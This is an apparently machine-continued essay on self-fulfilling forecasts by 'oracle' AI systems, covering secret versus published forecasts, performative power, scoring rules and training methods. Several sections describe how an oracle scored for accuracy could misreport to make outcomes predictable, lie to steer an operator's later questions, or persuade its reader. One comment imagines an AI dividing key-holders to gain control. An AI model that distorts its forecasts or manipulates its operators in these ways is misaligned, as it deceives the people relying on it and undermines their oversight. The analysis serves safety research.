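
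This works only if the warning changes how much money goes into new investments. If existing shares pass from one owner to another, the companies have the same money to spend. The firms must also be able to tell good candidates from bad ones. Levmore expects self-defeating forecasts to disappear if the same situation keeps recurring, because investors will learn to anticipate the effect, but he admits that his theory is hard to test. In this example, secrecy would have made Buffett's warning more accurate but left investors' money in worse projects, so reducing a forecast's influence is not always an improvement.

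In his essay, Levmore also argues for testing forecasters on predictions they don't announce, so that readers' reactions can't affect the results. But he warns that the listener has to be certain the forecaster hasn't told other audiences something different. A tipster could tell half of his clients that a share will rise and the other half that it will fall, and the next day the half who got the correct forecast will be impressed. This trick is easier when clients keep their forecasts secret from each other.

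### Performative power

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposes a measure of how far a firm can steer a population. Hardt and colleagues designed it for competition law, where regulators struggle to define a digital platform's market. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later illustrated it with a traffic service that can alter traffic by changing its published predictions.

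The measure compares each participant's data under the firm's current conduct with what the data would be if the firm took some other action, and averages the differences over all participants. Performative power, P, is the largest average difference that any available action could produce:

P = max over actions a of the average over participants u of E[dist(z(u), z_a(u))]

Here z(u) is the participant's current data, z_a(u) is the data after action a, dist is the chosen measure of difference, and E is the expected value. (The formal definition uses a supremum, which also covers cases where no single action reaches the maximum.)

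If participants are alike, this measure supports the case for a small audience. In one of the models, each participant picks one of C firms at random, so a change by a single firm reaches 1/C of the participants on average and has 1/C of the effect a monopolist could achieve.

However, an average can be small even when one participant has a large effect on the outcome. In the village shop example, with one landlord and 4,999 villagers, let P be the share of people whose behaviour changes when the survival report moves from 0 to 1. P is almost 1 if only the villagers read the report, because nearly everyone changes, but only 0.0002 if the landlord alone reads it, because one person in 5,000 changes. The shop's chance of survival rises by 0.5 in both cases.

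Hardt and colleagues let the investigator choose the participants and what to record about them, so their definition can cover this case. If the shop is the only participant and the investigator records whether it survives, P is at least 0.5 for either audience. The measure is misleading only when an investigator counts changes in readers' behaviour and weights all readers equally.

This choice affects what the investigator concludes about the oracle's incentives. Hardt and colleagues prove that steering people can improve a forecaster's accuracy score by at most 4 × L × P over learning from past data alone, where L measures how sensitive the score is to changes in the data. The bound holds only if P covers the outcomes the oracle forecasts. An investigator who used 0.0002 for P would conclude that the oracle had almost nothing to gain by influencing the landlord.

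In another of their models, people change their own features to get a favourable decision from a firm, and the firm has the most power when it can tailor its decisions to each person. This suggests that giving private answers to a million users is very different from giving one to a single operator, even though each answer has only one reader in both cases.

### When the argument for secrecy holds

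Keeping a forecast secret reduces its influence when the public's slope is large and positive, the report would greatly change what the public believes, and the operator's own slope is small. If the fuel manager had the whole slope of 0.7 and the motorists had none, the correct report would be 0.83 whether or not she published it. If the public would have acted against the forecast, secrecy could increase its influence.

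The forecast also has to stay unknown, and locking it away may not be enough. Hubinger and colleagues consider an extreme form of secrecy in which nobody sees the prediction at all. People would commit in advance to ignoring the model's output if a random number generator produced a certain number, then ask the model to predict what happens in that case. Hubinger and colleagues are pessimistic about this because other AI models might infer what the first model would have predicted, and people might act on those models' answers instead. They are somewhat more hopeful about asking only about worlds that contain no powerful AI systems. A competitor with a similar oracle might likewise be able to infer an operator's secret forecast without stealing it.

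## When does a single powerful reader increase a forecast's influence?

Keeping a forecast secret prevents the public from reacting to it, even where their reaction would have restrained the operator. The argument against a small audience includes the claims that a powerful operator still has influence when the forecast is secret and that secrecy increases that influence. Each claim needs separate support.

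In the linear model, the forecast's influence through the operator survives a restricted audience because the operator's slope stays the same whoever else reads the report. Michael Wilson made this point on a mailing list in December 2005, when he warned that anyone who asks an oracle for a plan lets it reshape the world with the asker as its "intermediary". The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) quoted the warning and replied to it in *Re: Passive AI*. Wilson nevertheless thought that moral and cautious researchers would probably reduce the overall risk if they built an oracle and used it in secret. He expected that once the public knew of it, someone would ask it how to build a far more dangerous AI.

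Wilson could hold both views without contradiction. If secrecy removes everyone else's influence and leaves the operator's unchanged, a small audience is usually still the better choice. The case against a small audience requires the stronger claim that secrecy increases the operator's influence.

### When the public would have pushed back

Suppose a hospital's chief executive asks an oracle how likely it is that the maternity ward will close this year. If nobody reacts, the chance is 0.25. The likelier closure looks to her, the fewer departing midwives she replaces, and her slope is 0.6. Residents who expect a closure campaign against it and raise money for staff, so their slope is −0.3. Without a forecast, everyone assumes that the ward is safe. If she publishes the report,

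f(p) = 0.25 + 0.6p − 0.3p

and the correct report is 0.25/0.7, or about 0.36. If she keeps it secret, the last term disappears and the correct report is 0.25/0.4, or about 0.63.

The published forecast adds 0.11 to the chance of closure and the secret one adds 0.38. The missing campaign directly accounts for 0.11 of this 0.27 difference. The other 0.16 arises because the chief executive reads a higher figure and hires fewer midwives.

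As in the fuel shortage, the result depends on what the public would have believed anyway. If residents had already put the chance at 0.36, secrecy would change nothing. A strong public reaction can also more than cancel the operator's. With an operator's slope of 0.1 and the same residents, a secret forecast would add 0.03 to the chance of closure, while a published one would subtract 0.04.

Secrecy increases the forecast's influence here because the forecast would have alarmed the public and they would have opposed what the operator was doing. No published study appears to measure how often that happens. Bank runs and fuel shortages suggest that people often act in ways that make a forecast come true, but they are more likely to act against one that warns of a decision they can still stop.

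The chief executive could also commit in advance to reacting half as strongly. Her slope would then fall to 0.3, and the correct secret report would be 0.36, the same as with publication. But she would also react half as strongly to warnings that have nothing to do with her own behaviour.

A fixed threshold is simpler to commit to, but an operator should set it above the highest probability her own reaction could produce. Suppose she promises to replace every midwife unless the report exceeds 0.5, and to replace none if it does. Reports of 0.25 and 0.85 would then both be correct, and the oracle's choice between them would decide the ward's prospects. If she sets the threshold at 0.9, only 0.25 is correct, because even replacing none would not raise the chance above 0.85.

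Promising to always take whichever action the forecasts favour works less well. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) cites a 2010 result by Othman and Sandholm showing that, under a broad class of scoring rules that treat outcomes symmetrically, a decision maker cannot be certain of identifying and taking the action she prefers.

### When only the operator knows

In the hospital example, the chief executive's slope is 0.6 whether or not she publishes the forecast. But an operator who relies on surprise can have more leverage when nobody else has seen it.

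Suppose an investor asks an oracle whether her bid for a rival company will succeed. The chance is 0.3 if she buys no shares beforehand, and she buys shares in proportion to the forecast. If only she has the forecast, she can buy quietly at today's price, and her purchases raise the chance by up to 0.4. If everyone has it, the share price jumps and the rival's board prepares its defences, so the same money raises the chance by at most 0.1. The correct forecast is therefore 0.5 if she keeps it secret and about 0.33 if she publishes it. Secrecy makes the forecast's effect six times as large, raising it from about 0.03 to 0.2. A state planning a surprise attack would benefit from secrecy in the same way, because a neighbour who had read the forecast would reinforce the border.

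Adding separate slopes for the operator and the public misses this effect, because the public's knowledge changes what the operator's actions can achieve. But secrecy lowers the leverage of operators who need other people's cooperation. A mayor who is the only person to have seen a flood forecast cannot evacuate a town without telling people why, and doctors will not act on a health minister's warning unless they believe it.

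The operator also tends to lose the advantage of surprise as she acts. For example, large purchases of shares move the price, and many countries require buyers to declare them above a certain size. So exclusive knowledge is most dangerous where the operator can finish acting before anyone can infer what she knows.

### When nobody outside can check

A powerful operator makes an oracle's mistakes harder to see. Suppose that a flaw leads the oracle to tell the chief executive 0.8 when the correct secret report is 0.625. She hires even fewer midwives, and the chance of closure rises to 0.73. The report was 0.175 too high, but it misses the actual chance by only 0.07. In the linear model, an excess of e in the report raises the event's probability by s × e, so the visible error is

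(1 − s) × e

Her slope is 0.6, so only 40% of the mistake shows. If she published the forecast and the residents reacted too, the total slope would be 0.3 and 70% would show. An auditor who wanted a gap of two standard errors before raising the alarm would need about 160 similar forecasts if they were kept secret, but about 65 if they were published. Publication also brings in people who know things the auditor doesn't. For example, a midwives' union could point out that the forecast caused the ward's staff shortage.

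The chief executive can restore part of this check without a wider audience. She could file each report with an auditor before acting on it, or publish it once the outcome is known. An auditor who takes no part in the decision does not increase the slope.

But a single operator gives an auditor little data. Suppose a head of government faces twenty comparable decisions in a decade and consults the oracle on ten of them, chosen at random. If the event in question happens in seven of those ten cases and in five of the others, the difference is only about one standard error. It could easily be due to chance, even though a real effect of that size would be very large.

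A second oracle might help. In one of their models, Hardt and colleagues show that two competing firms can be enough to reduce performative power to zero if their services are perfect substitutes, because people who dislike one firm's terms can go to the other. That result is about customers choosing between firms, and it applies only partly to forecasts. An operator with two independent oracles could catch a flaw in one. But if both are accurate and account for her reaction, both will forecast 0.63. Their agreement would make her confident in the number without showing her that her own hiring decisions produced much of it.

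### Learning to predict one person

An oracle that answers the same person many times can learn how she reacts. Suppose she acts on any report above a fixed threshold, and the oracle can see whether she acted. It could locate her threshold to within 0.001 after ten answers by choosing each report to halve the remaining range. This would require planning across answers, which not every oracle does, but even answers given for other reasons would gradually reveal the threshold. The oracle can also learn from her questions what she is worried about and which options she is considering.

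But a crowd can be easier to predict than an individual. In the village shop example, if each of 5,000 villagers is as likely as not to return after reading the forecast, and they decide independently, the share who return will almost always be within 1.5 percentage points of half. That puts the shop's chance of survival within 0.01 of its expected value. If the landlord is equally undecided about cutting the rent, his decision will move the shop's chance 0.25 above or below its expected value. An oracle with a large audience also sees thousands of reactions to each forecast, rather than the single reaction it would get from one operator.

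Unpredictability protects the landlord less than it seems to. If she follows half of all reports above 0.5 and ignores the rest, such a report still raises the shop's chance by 0.25 on average. The oracle just can't tell which reports she will follow. Unpredictability also conflicts with publicly committing to a decision rule, which makes her as predictable as possible. A well-chosen rule protects her better, because it limits what the oracle could do even with perfect knowledge of her.

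### Persuasion in prose

If the oracle gives only a probability, the operator can react only to the number. An answer in prose can add reasons, examples and rebuttals, which may affect how far she moves towards the forecast. Suppose the chief executive is sceptical of bare numbers and reacts to them half as strongly as she would if convinced. Her slope is then 0.3 and the correct secret report is 0.36. If an explanation convinces her, the slope returns to 0.6 and the correct report becomes 0.63.

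*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive current AI systems are, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation of about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

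| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of an online panel | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
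| AI | An instruction to persuade with information | About 13 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human reply length and typing speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were almost as likely to suspect an honest partner of making things up as a dishonest one.

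These results support limiting an oracle to short answers, but they don't show that this removes the problem. The restricted AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

We can be less certain that the findings apply to an expert operator. The experts in the title were the persuaders, and the people they tried to persuade were paid volunteers with no responsibility for the policies. None of the experiments tested a professional deciding a matter in their own field. One result suggests that prior knowledge helps people resist persuasion by the AI a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants at the 25th percentile of prior knowledge of the issue and 5.4 points among those at the 75th. But we can infer little from this about how far the better-informed participants moved in total.

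The researchers also instructed the AI to persuade, which an oracle is not instructed to do, so the experiments measure how persuasive such systems can be when asked. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again five to ten months later, most of the AI's effect had faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading does not protect an operator who decides on the same afternoon. For one who consults the oracle every week, the important question is whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, which the experiments did not test.

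### Can training protect the operator?

A single reader is easy to train, which is impossible with a million. The most useful thing to teach her is that a correct forecast already accounts for her reaction to it. A chief executive who understands this will see that 0.63 is the chance of closure if she cuts hiring, as the oracle expects her to. If she keeps replacing midwives, the chance is 0.25.

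General familiarity with AI may not be enough. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) studied how people behave when they believe that an AI has predicted their own choice. A sole operator is in a similar position, since a forecast of an event she largely controls is partly a forecast of what she will do. Participants could take either Box B alone or both Box A and Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were already fixed, so taking both always paid $1 more than taking Box B alone.

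In the larger of the two single-choice experiments with these boxes, more than 40% of participants gave up the certain dollar when they thought an AI had made the prediction, compared with 15% when they thought a random process had filled the box. There was no real prediction, and participants didn't know what the AI had supposedly predicted. Those who knew more about AI were more likely to give up the dollar. This exploratory correlation is some evidence against the idea that only people who know little about AI defer to predictions, but it doesn't show that learning about AI makes people more susceptible.

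A further experiment ran for five rounds and showed participants the AI's prediction after each one. The supposed AI made the same prediction every time, yet its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. Naito and Shirado interpret this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, but at least part of it has a simpler explanation. The rise came from the group for whom the AI always predicted both boxes. Box B was always empty for this group, so anyone who took it alone earned nothing and had good reason to take both next time. Yet 31% still took only Box B in the last round. This suggests that experiencing failed predictions in training would correct an operator's deference slowly.

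### The oracle's influence and the operator's power

An oracle can give its operator great power without influencing the events it forecasts. A grain trader with the only reliable forecast of next month's rainfall could become rich without affecting the rain. An oracle can also greatly influence events while leaving its operator worse off. If the chief executive wanted to keep the maternity ward open, a forecast that led her to stop hiring made that harder.

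The literature on oracles has long treated misuse by an oracle's owners and risk from the oracle itself as separate dangers. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI* (2013), Stuart Armstrong acknowledges that owners could use an oracle selfishly or destructively. He argues that the oracle itself also poses a risk, because users remain open to manipulation and may come to depend on it, although oracles are still safer than general AIs.

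In his 2005 reply to Wilson, Bostrom wrote that people who could question an oracle would be "in a very powerful position". He thought the right to ask would have to be limited, if only to keep terrorists from using the oracle, and he doubted that anyone could ensure the best people were chosen to hold that right. But he pointed out that the same difficulty arises with any powerful AI, since some group has to control the first one.

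Chapter 10 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares oracles with "genies", which carry out a command and wait for the next, and "sovereigns", which pursue long-range aims on their own. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom warns that people might misuse an oracle even if it works as intended. He also thinks it is less obvious than it seems that an oracle is the safest of the three, partly because of the dependence on a single human.

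Clay Farris Naff, a writer commenting on the summary, went further, arguing that an oracle could free a domineering person from the institutions that normally restrain such people. He therefore favored giving an AI some autonomy, such as the ability to refuse a genocidal command. This would reduce the operator's power by increasing the AI's, which defeats the purpose of building a system that only answers questions. Another commenter compared the problem to a nuclear launch that requires several people to act together, but feared that a capable AI could divide the key-holders and gain control through one of them.

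Restricting the audience can therefore reduce the oracle's influence while increasing the operator's power. In the fuel shortage, the manager who keeps the forecast to herself prevents a panic and also becomes the only person in the region who knows how likely a shortage is. In the takeover, secrecy increases both the oracle's influence and the operator's power. The oracle's developer may also gain. Hackenburg and colleagues note that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, the companies that build it could influence a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A government that is an oracle's only reader similarly depends on whoever trained the oracle.

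## Would an oracle scored for accuracy aim at a self-fulfilling forecast?

An oracle scored for accuracy would try to influence events only if its training or design rewarded it for the effects of its forecasts. Even then, it would usually choose a slightly wrong forecast that makes the outcome easier to predict over a self-fulfilling one.

An oracle can influence events without having a reason to use that influence. A barometer in a fishing port influences whether the boats go out, but it would show the same pressure whatever the boats did. In the linear model, the slope s measures an oracle's influence and depends on its readers. Whether the oracle has a reason to use that influence depends on how its developers score and train it.

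### The Brier score

The most common measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25 (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, 2026).

Suppose an event has a 0.3 chance of happening whatever anyone forecasts. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 0.3 has an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.22 for a forecast of 0.2 and 0.30 for a forecast of 0. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule because the honest forecast has the best expected score.

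This result depends on the words "whatever anyone forecasts". Boeken and colleagues quote a 1956 paper in which John McCarthy explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. That assumption fails when the client is a powerful operator who can influence it.

### The best-scoring report when readers react

If the event's probability is f after a report of p, the forecaster scores (1 − p)² with probability f and p² with probability 1 − f. The expected score, or expected loss, is therefore

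f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p² = f(1 − f) + (p − f)²

On the right-hand side, (p − f)² is the squared error of the report, and f(1 − f) measures how unpredictable the event is, from zero for a certainty to 0.25 for an even chance. A forecaster can improve its score only by reducing the error, unless it can affect f. In that case it may also gain by making the event more predictable, even if this adds some error.

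Putting the linear model, f = b + sp, into this formula gives

L(p) = (1 − 2s)p² + (s − 2b)p + b

If s is below 0.5, the graph of L is a valley, and its lowest point is at

p = (2b − s) / (2(1 − 2s))

or at 0 or 1 if this value falls outside the possible range. If s is above 0.5, the graph is a hill, so the lowest loss is always at one end. A report of 0 loses b and a report of 1 loses 1 − b − s, and the best-scoring report is whichever loses less. It is generally not a fixed point. A report of 1, for example, is correct only if it makes the event certain.

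The fuel shortage and the maternity ward both have b = 0.25, but their slopes differ, and secrecy changes the slopes in opposite directions. The table shows what an oracle would report in each case if it minimized its expected loss.

| Forecast | Total slope | Correct report | Best-scoring report | Resulting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel shortage, published | 0.7 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Fuel shortage, secret | 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
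| Ward closure, published | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Ward closure, secret | 0.6 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.85 |

Keeping the forecast secret removes the incentive to announce that a fuel shortage is certain, but it creates an incentive to announce that the ward is certain to close. Both secret forecasts have only one reader. The result depends on the total slope, and the number of readers matters only through its effect on that slope. These figures are calculated from the model, not measured from a real oracle.

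With b = 0.25, the best-scoring report is 0.25 at every slope from 0 up to 0.5, and 1 at every slope above it. If an operator gained a little power and her slope rose from 0.49 to 0.51, the resulting chance would jump from 0.37 to 0.76. The best-scoring report also depends on b. On route 12, where b is 0.2 and s is 0.5, it is 0, which leaves the route with a 0.2 chance of survival, half of what the correct report would have produced.

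For slopes below 0.5, the formula for the best-scoring report can also be written in terms of the fixed point, p\*:

p = p\* + s(p\* − 0.5) / (1 − 2s)

So if readers push the outcome towards the forecast, the best-scoring report is further from 0.5 than the correct one. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* derives this formula with an extra term for audits that penalise misreporting. If an auditor of the secret ward forecast adds a penalty equal to the squared gap between the oracle's report and the correct one, the best-scoring report falls from 1 to about 0.72. A heavier penalty would bring it closer to the correct report of 0.63, but it would never reach it. The auditor would also have to know the correct report, and it is unclear how anyone would impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

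An operator who acts only when a prediction is above a threshold creates a different incentive. *Joint Scoring Rules* describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. The best-scoring prediction for them is exactly 70%, which leaves them without the extra care and has an expected loss of 0.13. Any higher prediction would save most of them but have an expected loss above 0.41.

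Even an honest report can be harmful. For the landlord who cuts the rent if the shop is likely to survive, the two correct reports, 0.25 and 0.75, have the same expected loss. If the shop's chance of surviving without a rent cut were 0.2 instead of 0.25, the lower report would score better. The oracle would then truthfully report 0.2, the landlord would not cut the rent, and the shop would probably close.

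### How wrong the best-scoring report can be

Researchers call the best-scoring report performatively optimal. They call a report performatively stable if no other report would score better with the event's probability held at the value that report produces. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, where only the honest report scores best, the stable reports are exactly the fixed points.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score, there are reaction functions with a single fixed point where some other report scores better than the fixed point. They also show that if a smooth reaction function is drawn at random from a broad class, the probability that a best-scoring report between 0 and 1 is a fixed point is zero.

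In the secret fuel forecast, for example, if the oracle lowers its report by 0.01 from the correct value, the squared error adds only 0.00006 to the expected loss. But the lower report also makes the shortage slightly less likely, and therefore more predictable, which reduces the expected loss by 0.00075. A small enough deliberate error almost always lowers the expected loss, because the penalty grows with the square of the error, while the gain from predictability grows in proportion to it.

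Oesterheld and colleagues also bound the error in the best-scoring report. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, the best-scoring report p differs from the event's resulting probability by at most s × |p − 0.5|, where s is the slope, so the error is never more than s/2. Under the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, the error is at most about 0.22s. In simulations with linear reaction functions, the largest errors reached these limits for slopes up to 0.5 and shrank at steeper slopes.

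The best-scoring fuel forecast is wrong by 0.05 whether or not the manager publishes it, so an auditor could not infer the oracle's influence from the size of the forecast's error.

The three correct reports in the bank run example are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Of these, 0.1 and 0.9 tie for the lowest expected Brier loss, at 0.09. A report of 1 does better than any of them, because it raises the chance of a run to about 0.95, so its expected loss is only 0.054. A newspaper's AI that minimised its expected loss would therefore announce the run as certain.

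For events with two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as its designer likes, provided the slope has a known limit. Such a rule is impractical because the penalty for a given mistake has to vary enormously with the probability. Oesterheld and colleagues compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. They prove that every rule with this guarantee has the same defect. If several reports are correct, the rule still favours the highest or the lowest.

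With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and for small slopes the error grows at least in proportion to the slope. A chief executive who asks whether the ward will close, shrink or stay as it is would already face this problem. In a simulation with five outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random reaction functions and found the best-scoring report for 948 of them. On average, that report was 0.10 away from the resulting probabilities and 0.15 away from the correct report. Random functions are a poor guide to how an actual operator behaves, so these averages show only that sizeable errors also occur outside contrived cases.

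### Which kinds of training reward influence

All these results describe an oracle that picks the report with the best expected score. Much ordinary training wouldn't produce such an oracle, even if the developers used the Brier score throughout.

Suppose a developer trains the secret ward forecaster by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model in whichever direction would have reduced its loss. After each forecast, the developer records whether the ward closed and moves the report slightly towards that outcome. The average movement is proportional to f(p) − p, which is positive below 0.625, negative above it and zero at 0.625, so training settles on the correct report. Each adjustment treats the outcome as fixed, even though a different report might have changed it.

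Other methods do take this into account. A policy gradient method tries out different reports and reinforces those followed by good scores, whatever the reason. It pushes the ward forecaster towards 1 if the forecaster starts above 0.25, and towards 0 if it starts below. A report of 0 scores better than nearby reports but worse than 1. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a developer could also reward influence by learning the average score that follows each possible report and then choosing the report with the best average.

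They find that several other procedures lead to correct or nearly correct reports, including repeatedly refitting the forecaster to the outcomes its last report produced and using a prediction market in which no trader has much weight. But refitting may never converge, as with the landlord who rescues the shop. In a toy example from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues' *Performative Prediction* (2020), the refitted model alternates between 0 and 1 forever, although 1/2 would score best.

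Training that leads to an honest report can also produce bad scores. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable point can be the worst-scoring choice. In the linear model, this happens when b = 0.2 and s = 0.6. The correct report is 0.5, with an expected loss of 0.25, and every other report has a lower loss. A developer who saw only the scores might conclude that the training had failed and switch to a method that rewards influence.

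*Joint Scoring Rules* lists four ways in which an AI could come to exploit its influence even if nobody deliberately trained it to:

- The model searches through possible predictions and chooses one by its expected score, either because its designers built it to or because it learned to.
- Something other than gradient descent selects among models, such as economic competition or population-based training, in which developers train many models at once and copy the most successful.
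- The model learns only from historical data and then generalises to a setting where its predictions affect outcomes.
- Developers create powerful models by some process that doesn't use gradients.

The danger from selection depends heavily on the slope. Suppose the chief executive tries two oracles on many similar wards and keeps the forecasts secret. One gives the correct report of 0.625 and loses 0.234 on average, while the other always reports 1 and loses 0.15. After about 80 forecasts from each, the difference would typically be two standard errors, and she would have good statistical grounds for keeping the manipulative one. If she published the forecasts, the best-scoring report would beat the correct one by less than 0.005, and she would need about 14,000 forecasts from each to reach two standard errors. With a weak slope, then, choosing between oracles by their records would hardly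 favour manipulation.

Some experimental evidence suggests that selection matters. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) tested whether learning systems would improve their performance by changing the data they receive, such as by changing a recommendation system's users. Population-based training led to high rates of this behaviour. A countermeasure worked in simple test environments but not in a simulated recommendation system.

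### How developers train forecasters now

Many AI forecasters already learn from a Brier-based reward. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes training them this way with reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, which samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses the negative Brier score as the reward for a 14-billion-parameter model.

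These methods could reward influence, but they are unlikely to when the questions have already been resolved. The 14-billion-parameter model trained on more than 110,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and its forecasts couldn't change those outcomes. This training doesn't teach the model to influence events, but it also doesn't determine how the model would behave once its forecasts could affect them.

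Training on live questions removes this protection. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that selects about 500 yes-or-no questions every day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. At 20:00, an AI agent searches the web and gives its probabilities. At 20:30 the next day, the system collects the outcomes, calculates the rewards and uses them to update the model. People can't change the temperature in Dallas by reacting to a forecast. But if the questions concerned a government's decisions and the head of government read the forecasts at 20:15, the reward could depend on how she responded.

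The design would probably weaken this incentive, because the system can sample several forecasts for a question but scores them all against the same outcome. If the operator's reaction makes that outcome more predictable, the other forecasts can score better too, so a method that compares the forecasts with each other would cancel much of the reward for influence. This is an inference from the method, which Han and colleagues did not test with a reader who acts on the forecasts.

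### When historical data can't settle the question

Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, examine what an oracle might learn from historical data alone. Honest reporting and score maximisation give identical answers on such data, because the forecasts never affected the outcomes. Their answers differ only after deployment. Suppose that a report of 0.8 would be correct if the oracle made it, and so would a report of 0.3. An oracle that maximises its expected score would choose 0.8, because it makes the outcome more predictable. An oracle that reports what it believes would have no preference.

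Hudson and Treutlein see some reason to expect honest reporting. Reporting honestly and maximising the score both require the oracle to estimate the probabilities, but maximising the score takes a further calculation that brings no benefit in training. Training may therefore favour honest reporting, the simpler policy. This argument is plausible but is not experimental evidence, and it is weaker for a model that has already learned to search for high-scoring answers in other tasks.

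### An oracle that plans across answers

So far, the oracle has treated each question separately. Hudson and Treutlein call such an oracle myopic. A non-myopic oracle considers how each answer will affect its later forecasts, so a slope of zero no longer removes its incentive to mislead.

Suppose the hospital's chief executive asks how likely it is that flu will arrive early this winter. She can't affect when it arrives, so the slope is zero, and the honest report is 0.3. If the report is above 0.5, she will cancel the winter's planned operations and ask ten questions about the empty operating theatres, each with a 0.1 chance of a surprise. Otherwise, she will ask ten questions about the theatres in use, each with an even chance of either answer.

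A myopic oracle reports 0.3. An oracle that minimises its total loss could report 0.6, which would add 0.09 to its loss on the flu question. If the lie changed her plans, it would reduce the oracle's loss by 0.16 on each of the next ten questions, or 1.6 in total. Lying would lower the oracle's expected total loss even if it had only a 6% chance of changing her plans.

Scoring details can change what benefits the oracle. An oracle that minimises total loss does best if the operator stops asking questions. If the developers instead award one point per question and subtract the loss, the oracle does best if she asks as many easy questions as possible. Hudson and Treutlein describe both incentives, which are unrelated to what the operator wants to know.

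An oracle may also be able to use later answers to help its earlier forecasts come true. Suppose it tells the chief executive in January that the ward has a 0.9 chance of closing this year, and she ignores it. In March she asks whether a recruitment campaign would attract enough midwives. A discouraging answer could persuade her not to try, which would make the January forecast more accurate. Measuring only her reaction to the January forecast would then understate the oracle's influence on the closure.

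If one operator asks every question, each answer can affect all the questions that follow, an effect that the slope leaves out. With a million unconnected users, one person's answer has almost no effect on what the others ask. But an oracle that gave them all similar answers could still shift their questions together, so a large audience is only partial protection.

Hudson and Treutlein think myopia may well be the default result of many training procedures, but they know of no current method that could confirm it in a particular model. Developers sometimes reward forecasters for several answers together. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains a forecasting agent to maximise its total reward over forecasts of the same event on several dates. Its training questions have already resolved, so an early forecast can't change the later evidence or the outcome, and honest forecasts maximise the total. If a live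 operator acted on the forecasts between those dates, the same objective could reward an early forecast for making the later ones easier.

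## What do confidential central bank forecasts and experiments show?

Confidential central bank forecasts show that powerful readers act on a secret forecast, and that their actions partly reveal it to everyone else. They don't show whether a smaller audience makes a forecast more or less influential, because no study of them compares audiences while holding everything else fixed.

### The Green Book

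Before each meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the main US interest rate, Federal Reserve staff economists forecast inflation, growth and unemployment. These forecasts appeared in the Green Book from 1964 to 2010 and now appear in its successor, the Tealbook. Committee members received the Green Book about six days before they met. The public has to wait about five years to read it, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcripts and other historical materials*. The Philadelphia Fed's *Tealbook (formerly Greenbook) Data Sets* describes the five-year delay as a rule and offers projections up to December 2020.

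The audience is a committee whose discussions include seven governors and twelve presidents of regional reserve banks. The committee resembles an operator with high leverage because its members make one decision together, and that decision affects inflation across the whole economy.

The forecast also contained information that outsiders lacked. Romer and Romer (1996), in *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, compared Green Book inflation forecasts from 1965 to 1991 with commercial ones. When the two differed, the best estimate of inflation was roughly the Green Book forecast, so anyone who had both could have ignored the commercial one. The result held without the early 1980s, when the staff foresaw a sharp fall in inflation that commercial forecasters missed. It also held when Romer and Romer used the previous month's Green Book.

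Romer and Romer give two reasons to doubt that the staff's advantage came from knowing what the committee was about to do. First, interest rates take at least three or four quarters to affect inflation, but the Green Book was already more accurate than commercial forecasts at one or two quarters. Second, high inflation forecasts tended to come before tighter policy, which suggests that the staff saw inflation coming and the committee responded. If the advantage had come from inside knowledge of policy, those forecasts would usually have come before looser policy, which raises inflation. Romer and Romer think the staff were most likely better at processing and interpreting information, which fits with the Federal Reserve putting far more resources into forecasting than even the largest commercial forecasters did.

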